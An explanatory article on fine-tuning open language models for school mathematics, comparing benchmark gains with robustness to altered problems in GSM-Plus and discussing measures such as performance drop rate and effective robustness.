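# Task-specific fine-tuning of open language models: benchmark gains and robustness

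## What do fine-tuning, benchmark gains and robustness mean here?

Task-specific fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on worked examples of one kind of task, such as school mathematics. It costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it can multiply the model's score on a standard test. A higher score does not show whether the model will still find the answer when the problem is reworded or includes an irrelevant detail. Researchers have studied that question mostly in mathematics, where a problem usually has a single right answer that a computer can check.

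A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of books, websites, papers and program code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim of pretraining as maximising the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens that actually come next. Training does this by adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model. It has been trained on a good deal of mathematics, but it simply continues text, and Wang and colleagues note that its output on a specific task is often repetitive or irrelevant. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and train further. Much of the early work on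 mathematics started from LLaMA-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. In mathematics, the prompt is a problem and the response is a written solution. In one problem, James buys five four-pound packs of beef at $5.50 a pound. The solution multiplies 5 by 4 to get 20 pounds, then 20 by $5.50 to get $110.

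The model takes in the problem and computes probabilities for the first token of the solution. The training program looks up the probability of the token that actually stands there and records its negative logarithm. Then it feeds in the problem plus that first token, whatever token the model would have picked, and scores the second token in the same way, and so on to the end. The loss for this one pair is the total:

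$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before that one, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities that the model computes with parameters $\theta$. This loss, called the negative log-likelihood, is the pretraining objective with the sign reversed and only the solution's tokens counted. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole data set, often several times.

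The loss doesn't measure whether the answer is right. If the provided solution contains a mistake, the loss falls as the model learns to reproduce it. The loss gives no credit for a different and equally valid route to $110 (each pack costs $22, and there are five), and a wrong digit in the final answer counts no more than an unexpected verb. Training also never uses the model's own attempts, because each prediction starts from the provided solution so far. In use, the model builds on its own earlier text, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

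A model's loss and the share of problems it solves don't always improve together. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters for 100 passes over the same school problems. The loss on unseen problems soon began to show overfitting, meaning that the model was fitting its training examples too closely, but the share of unseen problems it solved on the first try kept rising.

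Models can still learn well by imitation. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) hold that training on long written reasoning pushes a model to learn how problems work rather than surface correlations. They also list severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the weaknesses of plain SFT. Either result is compatible with a low loss. A model might lower its loss on the beef problem by working out what the price applies to, or by learning that problems containing "each" and "per" tend to end in a product. On ordinary test problems, the two approaches would often give the same answer.

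### Written reasoning, filtered data and rewards

The solutions in these data sets usually contain a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps written out before the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model to output the answer alone, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy on harder problems fell when their models wrote out steps first, although training on worked solutions gave better results than training on answers alone. Newer models often produce a long chain of thought, in which they also explore an approach, check it and backtrack.

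Good written solutions are expensive, so developers generate them with models. In rejection sampling, a model produces several solutions to each training problem, and the developer keeps only those whose final answer matches the known one. This brings correctness into SFT through the data, since the loss stays the same. However, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the filter keeps those too.

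Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts at problems, which researchers call on-policy data. A program compares each attempt's final answer with the known one, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. This requires the correct final answer but not a reference solution. Wang and colleagues distinguish rewards for the final outcome from rewards for individual steps. Like rejection sampling, an outcome reward doesn't check whether the steps are correct.

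### Two tests and five models

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The standard split has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Only the final numerical answer counts towards the score. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems built from a common template, arguing that success on the test problems would then mean more. This is a fair argument, but the test problems still share the length, style and conventions of the training problems, including the convention that every question has an answer.

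MATH, the harder test, is a set of 12,500 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour to work by hand. A student who did not like mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

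A benchmark gain is the rise in accuracy on a test like these after fine-tuning. In 2023 the gains were very large. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, report 14.6% on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 66.5% for their fine-tuned version of it, a gain of almost 52 percentage points. MetaMath was one of several open models of that year which developers had fine-tuned on mathematics problems with worked solutions, or math SFT models for short. Five of them recur in the research on robustness:

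- MetaMath answers in prose. Its 395,000 training examples all derive from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, rephrased problems, turned some around so that the answer was known and one of the numbers was missing, and wrote new solutions, which Yu and colleagues filtered by rejection sampling.
- MAmmoTH can answer either in prose or as a Python program that a computer then runs. Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *MAmmoTH*, compiled 260,000 examples from 13 data sets. The model writes prose by default and a program on request.
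- ToRA alternates between the two within one solution: some reasoning in words, a piece of code, the output of the code, more words. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, began with 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4 and expanded them to 69,000, partly with their own models' correct attempts. They call the first stage of the training, which uses the SFT loss, "imitation learning".
- Abel answers in prose. The research group behind it, in GAIR's *Generative AI for Math*, credits its results to SFT alone, with great care over the data. The data remain unreleased.
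- SEGO answers in programs. Zhao (2023), in *SEGO*, trained it to work through intermediate goals, using problems from GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

MetaMath, ToRA, Abel and MAmmoTH all have versions built on LLaMA-2. SEGO and some versions of MAmmoTH and ToRA start from Code Llama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 further on program code.

These gains overturned some forecasts. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Two and a half years later ToRA reached 40.1% with 7 billion, although it had a better base model and could hand its calculations to a computer. At least four of the five models trained on problems from the GSM8K training set, so the test set measured them on problems very similar to those they had practised.

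### Robustness, and Janet's ducks

Robustness here means how well a model's accuracy holds up when someone changes the problems in ways that should not defeat a person who understands them. In AI safety, the word often means resistance to misuse, such as whether a model keeps refusing dangerous requests when users try to trick it. That is a different property, because the changed problems involve no attacker or attempt to cause harm. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still get an arithmetic problem wrong when someone adds a sentence to it, and the reverse is also possible.

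An alteration of this kind is called a perturbation. In *GSM-PLUS*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) applied eight types of perturbation to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, producing 10,552 new problems. GPT-4 drafted them, and human annotators revised nearly a fifth. In one of the original problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. She therefore sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and makes $18 a day.

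| Perturbation | Name in GSM-PLUS | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Numerical substitution | 20 eggs laid, 5 eaten, 6 baked, $3 each | $27 |
| More digits | Digit expansion | 1,600 eggs laid, 300 eaten, 400 baked | $1,800 |
| Fractions and decimals | Integer-decimal-fraction conversion | A quarter of the 16 eggs eaten, 4 baked, $2.50 each | $20 |
| Added step | Adding operation | Two more eggs go into a hair mask | $14 |
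| Reversed question | Reversing operation | Janet makes $18 a day; what does an egg cost? | $2 |
| Rewording | Problem understanding | Same facts in different words | $18 |
| Distractor | Distractor insertion | Two eggs go to a parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | $18 |
| Missing fact | Critical thinking | The number of eggs laid is absent | None |

Changing the numbers or making them longer doesn't change the method, which is to subtract twice and then multiply. The version with fractions adds a step, since a quarter of 16 has to be converted to 4 before the subtraction. The reversed question uses the same nine eggs, but the last step is a division, 18 ÷ 9. In the distractor version, the parrot's two eggs and the neighbour's two cancel out, so a solver who subtracts every number will get the wrong answer.

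Of the eight alterations, rewording is the cleanest test of robustness, because it changes neither the facts nor the calculation. Adding a step makes the problem longer, which gives even a solver with a sound method more chances to make a mistake, so some loss of accuracy may simply reflect difficulty. Li and colleagues tried to keep the problems at grade-school level, though, and the people they tested did no worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Reversed questions were the hardest to produce, and fewer than a third of GPT-4's drafts of them satisfied the annotators.

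Problems that leave out a necessary fact are a different kind of test. The correct response is to point out that the problem has no answer, and a training set filtered for correct final answers contains no examples of that response. Li and colleagues describe a problem in which a boy scores four points in the first half of a game and an unspecified number "more" in the second. The 13-billion-parameter ToRA wrote a program that doubled the four and answered 12.

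This matters to anyone who chooses a model by its score. Suppose a company is choosing between the 7-billion-parameter versions of MetaMath and ToRA for a homework helper. They score almost the same on GSM8K, 66.7% and 67.5%, but on the problems with distractors they score 36.7% and 26.0%, according to the benchmark's project page, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating the Robustness of LLMs*. Children's questions include irrelevant details and sometimes leave out a number needed for the answer.

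## Does fine-tuning on mathematics make a model more robust or only more accurate?

The gap between MetaMath and ToRA on distractors shows that some kinds of fine-tuning leave a model more robust than others do. Finding out whether fine-tuning improves robustness at all requires comparing each math SFT model with its base model. Li and colleagues published the figures for that comparison in 2024 and concluded that fine-tuning raises accuracy, while robustness depends more on the base model and the data. Their results favor fine-tuning somewhat more than that conclusion suggests.

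### How the test works

GPT-4 drafted each of the 10,552 variations in GSM-Plus from the original problem, its worked answer and a description of one perturbation, with instructions to edit as little as possible. It then solved the problems it had written. Some drafts left out the requested change, some included distractors that altered the answer, and some were too hard for grade school. Five annotators, who had first passed a trial on 24 variations, revised 18.85% of the drafts. At least three annotators judged each item in a tenth of the set, and they agreed 90% of the time.

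GPT-4 is also one of the 25 models studied, so its own drafts might have been easier for it. It solved 87.4% of them before the annotators corrected them and 85.6% afterwards, so any advantage was small. In July 2024 Li and colleagues released a corrected data set without oddities such as people aged over 100, and reported that models performed similarly on it.

The other 24 models are GPT-3.5-Turbo, seven open base models and 16 math SFT models. Li and colleagues gave the base models eight solved examples in the prompt. They also hired three people through a crowdsourcing platform to solve 50 of the original problems and their 400 variations. The three got 96.8% of the originals and 98.8% of the variations right. They did worst on variations with an added step, at 87.5%.

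### The performance drop rate

Li and colleagues measure robustness mainly by the performance drop rate (PDR), the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses on the altered problems:

$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_a|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_a}\mathbb{I}[\mathrm{LM}(x)=y]}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{I}[\mathrm{LM}(x)=y]}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of original problems and $\mathcal{D}_a$ the set of altered ones. $\mathrm{LM}(x)$ is the model's answer to problem $x$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that answer matches the correct answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The fraction is accuracy on the altered problems divided by accuracy on the originals. The 7-billion-parameter MetaMath solves 66.72% of the originals and 44.35% of the altered problems. The fraction is therefore 0.665, which gives a PDR of 33.5%. A lower PDR is better, and the human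 testers' was −2.05% because they did slightly better on the altered problems.

PDR measures the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, but it is easy to misread as a difference in percentage points. In *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation*, Ehab and Hamdi (2026) call GPT-4's PDR of 8.23% an absolute drop, but GPT-4's accuracy fell by 7.67 points, from 93.25% to 85.58%. The two figures are far apart for weak models such as LLaMA-2-7B, which lost only 5.3 points but 39.5% of its original accuracy. Li and colleagues also report accurately solved pairs (ASP), the share of pairs in which a model solves both the original problem and its variation. PDR and ASP can rank models differently.

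### Sixteen models and their base models

The table compares each math SFT model with its base model. Mistral is an open model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, and MAmmoTH-Coder is the version of MAmmoTH that starts from Code Llama. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | GSM8K, before → after | Altered problems, before → after | PDR, before → after | Change in PDR |
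|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | MetaMath | 13.4 → 66.7 | 8.1 → 44.4 | 39.5 → 33.5 | −6.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | ToRA | 13.4 → 67.5 | 8.1 → 43.6 | 39.5 → 35.4 | −4.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Abel | 13.4 → 59.5 | 8.1 → 37.1 | 39.5 → 37.7 | −1.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | MAmmoTH | 13.4 → 52.8 | 8.1 → 32.1 | 39.5 → 39.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | MetaMath | 39.6 → 77.8 | 26.2 → 56.3 | 33.9 → 27.7 | −6.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | MAmmoTH-Coder | 25.3 → 59.9 | 15.1 → 38.7 | 40.6 → 35.3 | −5.2 |
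| Code Llama 7B | SEGO | 25.3 → 68.7 | 15.1 → 44.7 | 40.6 → 34.9 | −5.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | MetaMath | 25.4 → 70.8 | 16.6 → 48.6 | 34.8 → 31.4 | −3.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Abel | 25.4 → 66.7 | 16.6 → 45.4 | 34.8 → 32.0 | −2.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | ToRA | 25.4 → 71.8 | 16.6 → 47.9 | 34.8 → 33.3 | −1.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | MAmmoTH | 25.4 → 62.4 | 16.6 → 40.8 | 34.8 → 34.6 | −0.2 |
| Code Llama 13B | MAmmoTH-Coder | 35.9 → 64.9 | 21.7 → 44.0 | 39.7 → 32.3 | −7.5 |
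| Code Llama 13B | SEGO | 35.9 → 72.5 | 21.7 → 49.3 | 39.7 → 32.0 | −7.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | MetaMath | 56.7 → 82.1 | 40.0 → 59.4 | 29.4 → 27.7 | −1.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Abel | 56.7 → 83.9 | 40.0 → 59.9 | 29.4 → 28.5 | −0.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | MAmmoTH | 56.7 → 75.9 | 40.0 → 53.4 | 29.4 → 29.6 | +0.2 |

PDR fell by 0.2 to 7.7 points in 15 of the 16 pairs and rose slightly in the other, the 70-billion-parameter MAmmoTH. Accuracy changed far more. Fine-tuning on MetaMath's data raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fivefold, from 13.42% to 66.72%, and its accuracy on the altered problems rose just as steeply. MetaMath therefore solves many more of the altered problems than LLaMA-2, even though its accuracy on them is still a third lower than on the originals.

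Li and colleagues write that the PDR of the math SFT models is "not significantly smaller" than that of their base models, and that fine-tuning may therefore struggle to improve robustness. Their two examples are LLaMA-2-13B against Abel and LLaMA-2-70B against MAmmoTH, the second of which is the only pair of the 16 in which PDR rose. They report no statistical test, so "significantly" seems to mean "by much". In that sense the conclusion is fair, since the median fall is about three points and the base models start at 29% to 41%. But fine-tuning does appear to have some effect on PDR, because otherwise one would expect about as many rises as falls. Li and colleagues themselves cite Code Llama's high PDR as a sign that robust reasoning needs task-specific fine-tuning.

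The table isn't enough to answer the question, though. Four of the 16 comparisons depend on LLaMA-2-7B's PDR, which is unstable because the model solved only 177 of the 1,319 original problems. If it had solved ten fewer of them and the same number of variations, its PDR would have been 35.9% instead of 39.5%. MetaMath's improvement would then shrink by more than half, and Abel and MAmmoTH would look less robust than their base model.

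The prompts also differed, since only the base models received solved examples. A base model's score can depend heavily on how researchers test it. For example, Ehab and Hamdi list two published GSM8K scores for Mistral-7B, 39.6% and 52.2%. A different prompt might have raised or lowered the base models' PDR.

Some pairs also differ in answer format. LLaMA-2 answered in prose, but Li and colleagues had MAmmoTH answer in programs. PDR barely changed in the three MAmmoTH models that start from LLaMA-2, whereas the same training data cut it by 5.2 and 7.5 points in Code Llama, which already answered in programs. Perhaps the switch to programs cancelled out a benefit of the training. However, Code Llama also started with a higher PDR, so it had more room to improve.

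### Size, base model and data

Performance dropped less in larger models. Abel's PDR was 37.7% at 7 billion parameters, 32.0% at 13 billion and 28.5% at 70 billion. LLaMA-2's PDR fell by a similar amount without fine-tuning, from 39.5% to 34.8% to 29.4%, so most of the larger Abel models' advantage over the smallest one existed before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also found that a good base model helps. Fine-tuning on MetaMath's data gave a PDR of 27.7% with Mistral and 33.5% with LLaMA-2-7B. Their text wrongly names the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 as the base of the second model, but their main table gives the correct one. The correction makes the example clearer, because Mistral's PDR was 5.6 points lower than LLaMA-2-7B's before fine-tuning and 5.8 points lower afterwards.

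The other example is harder to interpret. At 13 billion parameters, MAmmoTH-Coder had a lower PDR than MAmmoTH, but its base model, Code Llama, had a higher PDR than LLaMA-2 (39.7% in the table, 41.24% in the text). Code Llama was the better base only in that it solved more of GSM8K. A base model's accuracy may therefore matter for robustness after fine-tuning, even when its own PDR is poor.

The choice of data also made a difference. LLaMA-2-7B had a PDR of 33.53% when fine-tuned on MetaMath, 35.39% on ToRA, 37.67% on Abel and 39.17% on MAmmoTH. Li and colleagues take this spread as evidence that the data set is critical. But the four models also differ in the form of their answers and in their training procedures, so the data may not account for all of it. The spread was smaller among the 13-billion-parameter versions, at 3.2 points.

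### Which alterations cause the losses

A single PDR averages over eight very different perturbations. The next table shows the PDR for each perturbation separately, for LLaMA-2-13B and the four models fine-tuned from it, calculated from accuracies in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Evaluating the Robustness of LLMs*. Each figure is the percentage of its GSM8K accuracy that the model lost, and a minus sign marks a gain.

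| Perturbation | LLaMA-2 (base) | MetaMath (prose) | Abel (prose) | ToRA (prose and programs) | MAmmoTH (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | −2 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| More digits | 10 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Fractions and decimals | 30 | 25 | 25 | 17 | 22 |
| Added step | 63 | 49 | 48 | 44 | 50 |
| Reversed question | 47 | 24 | 38 | 36 | 45 |
| Rewording | −8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Distractor | 39 | 39 | 32 | 52 | 41 |
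| Missing fact | 99 | 93 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

Fine-tuning helped most consistently on problems with added steps, where all 16 math SFT models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than their base models did. This may reflect skill as much as robustness, since the added steps also make the problems harder.

When the problems were given new numbers, all 11 models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2, at every size, lost a larger share of their accuracy than the base model did, while models fine-tuned from Mistral or Code Llama mostly lost less. New numbers don't change the method needed to solve a problem, so a model that has learned a sound method should lose very little accuracy. The larger losses may occur because training on problems derived from GSM8K prepares models particularly well for the tidy numbers in the original test.

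Rewording the problems barely reduced accuracy, which surprised Li and colleagues. The base model didn't lose accuracy either, so this test, otherwise the cleanest one for robustness, left little for fine-tuning to improve. Some of GPT-4's rewordings may also be easier to follow than the originals. For example, the Mistral version of MetaMath failed a problem about two people's ages but solved the reworded version.

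MetaMath did much better than the other models on reversed questions. But Yu and colleagues had trained it on 110,000 similar problems, so the result is weaker evidence that it can adapt to unfamiliar ones.

### Programs and prose

Models that write programs use a computer for the arithmetic, and they handled long numbers and fractions better, but they could still set up the wrong calculation. The 13-billion-parameter SEGO solved a problem in which Paul has 80 marbles and loses a quarter of them. When the problem gave the quarter as "0.25 of his total marbles", SEGO's program subtracted 0.25 from 80.

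Irrelevant details caused similar errors. In one problem, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her own $100, so he ends up with $120. The altered version adds that Sophia buys a book for $30, which doesn't change the answer. The 13-billion-parameter MAmmoTH wrote a program that subtracted 0.2 (for the one fifth) and 30 (for the book) from 100 and printed 69.8. Li and colleagues observe that the program turned every condition in the problem into a variable, whether or not it was relevant.

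They conclude that models that answer in prose resist distractors better than models that write code. The losses of 52% for ToRA and 32% for Abel fit that conclusion, but MetaMath and MAmmoTH have nearly equal losses. To illustrate the contrast, the paper's text gives losses of 16.1% for Abel and 23.2% for MAmmoTH-Coder, both at 13 billion parameters, but the accuracies on the project page give nearly equal distractor losses of 32% and 33%.

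### Problems with a missing fact

Every open model failed badly when a necessary fact was missing. All the math SFT models that write programs, including ToRA, scored 0.0%. Those that answer only in prose scored between 1.0% and 10.6%, compared with 47.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 67.5% for GPT-4 and 100% for the human testers. Fine-tuning can't fully explain these failures, since no size of LLaMA-2 scored above 0.3%.

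The scoring method probably contributes to the zeros. Li and colleagues accept a response if it contains a listed expression such as "does not specify" or "cannot determine". A model trained only to produce calculations would rarely write one. These problems also raise every open model's PDR. A model that scored zero on them and lost nothing on the other seven types would still have a PDR of 12.5%. Excluding them lowers the 7-billion-parameter ToRA's PDR from 35.4% to 26.2%.

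Prompting helped some models more than others. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that tells GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract the key facts, work towards one subgoal at a time, check each calculation and answer "None" if no valid answer exists. On a sample of 120 problems with a missing fact, accuracy rose from 40.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 54.2%. The 70-billion-parameter MAmmoTH's results hardly changed across four established prompting methods, which Li and colleagues attribute to its task-specific training.

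### Newer models on the same problems

The open models in this study have long been superseded. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on the GSM-Plus variations of 100 GSM8K problems, excluding variations with a missing fact. PDR averaged 5.19% and ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 to 7.0% for Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. On the full set of problems, with the same exclusion, Li and colleagues had measured 18.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Abel and 5.5% for GPT-4. The two studies used different samples and scoring methods, but the gap between Abel and the newer models is too large for those differences to explain. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also reports that stronger models are largely unaffected by changes of format and wording.

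Problems with a missing fact have remained difficult for longer than other perturbations. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), the general-purpose open models Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B exceed 85% on most types of perturbation but do notably worse when a fact is missing. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) translated the problems into Bengali and tested six open models. With chain-of-thought prompting, the models solved 69% to 92% of the reworded problems but only 11% to 33% of those with a missing fact. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because, without that prompting, Qwen3-32B scored 14% on the original problems and 48% on reworded versions, which suggests a fault in the prompting or the scoring.

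## Does the answer depend on how robustness is measured?

Whether fine-tuning improved robustness in Li and colleagues' study depends heavily on the measure. PDR improved (fell) in 15 of the 16 comparisons between a math SFT model and its base model, but the percentage-point gap in accuracy between original and altered problems widened in all 16. A third measure, which pairs each problem with its variations, improved in all 16. All three measures use the same set of answers.

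| Measure | LLaMA-2 7B | MetaMath 7B | Comparisons in which the fine-tuned model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on altered problems | 8.1% | 44.4% | 16 of 16 |
| Gap between original and altered problems | 5.3 points | 22.4 points | 0 of 16 |
| PDR | 39.5% | 33.5% | 15 of 16 |
| Altered problems solved, given that the original was solved | 29.6% | 56.8% | 16 of 16 |

### Following the pairs

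The last row derives from accurately solved pairs (ASP), the share of pairs in which a model solves both the original problem and its variation:

$$\mathrm{ASP} = \frac{1}{N\,|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y;\,x',y')}\mathbb{I}[\mathrm{LM}(x)=y]\cdot\mathbb{I}[\mathrm{LM}(x')=y']$$

Here $x'$ is a variation of the problem $x$, $y'$ is its correct answer, and $N = 8$ is the number of variations per problem. ASP was 4.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and 37.9% for the 7-billion-parameter MetaMath. ASP cannot exceed a model's accuracy on the original problems, so a model can get a high ASP largely by being accurate on them. The 70-billion-parameter Abel had a higher ASP than GPT-3.5-Turbo (55.3% against 51.4%), though it lost a larger share of its accuracy on the altered problems (28.5% against 16.9%).

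Dividing ASP by accuracy on the originals gives conditional accuracy, the share of variations a model solves when it has solved the original. For LLaMA-2-7B this is 3.97 ÷ 13.42, or 29.6%, and for MetaMath it is 37.91 ÷ 66.72, or 56.8%.

LLaMA-2-7B failed 70% of the variations on problems it had solved in their original form, much more than its PDR of 39.5% suggests. The PDR is lower because half of the model's correct answers to altered problems were on variations of problems it had originally got wrong, and these successes offset the failures. Such answers make up only 15% of MetaMath's correct answers to altered problems, so its PDR is less misleading.

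### Why every measure moves with accuracy

The gap in percentage points is the easiest measure to dismiss. LLaMA-2-7B solved 13.4% of the original problems, so it could lose at most 13.4 points, while MetaMath could lose five times as many.

PDR corrects for that, but greater skill can still lower it. For example, a solver that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 51% of three-step problems and 41% of four-step ones, a PDR of 20%. If practice raises its success rate per step to 95%, it solves 86% and 81%, and its PDR is only 5%. The solver has become better at individual steps, but it handles altered problems the same way as before.

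Conditional accuracy has a similar weakness. If solving the original problem were unrelated to solving an altered version, conditional accuracy would equal accuracy on the altered problems, which rose from 8.1% to 44.4%. A large part of the rise in conditional accuracy from 29.6% to 56.8% could therefore reflect MetaMath solving more problems of every kind. Conditional accuracy is still the most useful figure for someone who has seen a model solve a problem and wants to know whether it will solve the next version.

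### The weight of one perturbation

PDR also depends on which perturbations a benchmark includes. Almost every open model fails nearly all the problems with a missing fact, and these failures account for about 12.5 points of its PDR.

Without the problems that lack a necessary fact, LLaMA-2-7B's PDR is 30.9%. MetaMath's is about 24% if one assumes that it never identified a missing fact. Li and colleagues' appendix gives 26.7%, but that implies MetaMath succeeded on about 12% of the excluded problems, slightly above the best rate on the project page for any math SFT model. Both figures are lower than the base model's PDR.

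The 70-billion-parameter MetaMath's PDR without these problems could be higher or lower than LLaMA-2-70B's, which is 19.4%. It is 22.1% in the appendix and about 17% under the simpler assumption. The appendix figure would require the model to have noticed a quarter of the missing facts, which is hard to reconcile with the project page, so the lower estimate is probably closer.

### Effective robustness

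Researchers in computer vision had already faced the problem of separating robustness from accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on photographs that other researchers had collected differently. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses much more. They therefore calculate how accurate a model should be on the new photographs, given its accuracy on the standard ones, and call any surplus its effective robustness:

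$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is a trend fitted to ordinary models. The trend is close to a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however much accuracy it loses on the new test.

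Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that such lines often fit very closely. More data or longer training moved models along the line but not off it. The pattern failed for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to images. It also failed for tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, where models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data can reverse the relationship. The alterations in GSM-Plus are also artificial, so one can't assume that a line fits there.

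A line fitted on the logit scale to the seven base models in Li and colleagues' study, relating GSM8K accuracy to accuracy on the altered problems, predicts the latter to within about 1.2 points for each model. For a model with MetaMath-7B's GSM8K score, the line predicts 49.5% on the altered problems. MetaMath-7B scored 44.4%, so its effective robustness is about −5 points. All 16 math SFT models fall below the line, by roughly 4 to 11 points, and they remain below it when problems with a missing fact are excluded.

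By this measure, the fine-tuned models are less robust than their accuracy would predict. However, the line is based on only seven models, none of which solved more than 57% of GSM8K, so nearly all the predictions extend beyond the data. Two models have similar enough accuracy on the original problems to be compared almost without the line. LLaMA-2-70B, without fine-tuning, solved 56.7% of the original problems and 40.0% of the altered ones. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Abel solved slightly more of the originals, 59.5%, but only 37.1% of the altered problems. Its conditional accuracy was also lower, at 49.8% against 57.0%.

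Fine-tuning had a similar effect on models that answer questions about a passage of text. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other sets of questions. Fully fine-tuned models had lower effective robustness than models that received only a prompt, with or without examples. In GPT-type models, effective robustness fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Even so, the best fine-tuned model did about as well on the other 15 sets as the best model given examples in its prompt. Its effective robustness was lower because it scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD.

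Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that the result also depends on when robustness is measured. Models pretrained on larger data sets showed effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but had lost it by the end.

However, there is a serious objection to applying the measure to GSM-Plus. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group appeared more robust than the other when the standard test came from the other group's dataset, because its score on that test was lower and so was the accuracy it had to beat.

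GSM8K matches the training data of most math SFT models but has no such relationship to the base models. Some or all of the shortfall may therefore mean only that GSM8K scores overstate the fine-tuned models' general ability. The scores would still mislead anyone using them to choose a model, but this would not show that fine-tuning had made the models more fragile.

Shi and colleagues address this by predicting accuracy from two standard tests, one for each kind of training data. In one comparison, this reduced an apparent advantage from 3.9 points to 0.6. Applying the method fairly to mathematics would need a second test that resembles none of the fine-tuning data, and many more base models, including some as accurate as the fine-tuned ones.

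Effective robustness is also not enough to judge whether training was worthwhile, because a model could gain it by doing worse on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the altered data. MetaMath's relative robustness is +36 points.

### Worked examples and repeated attempts

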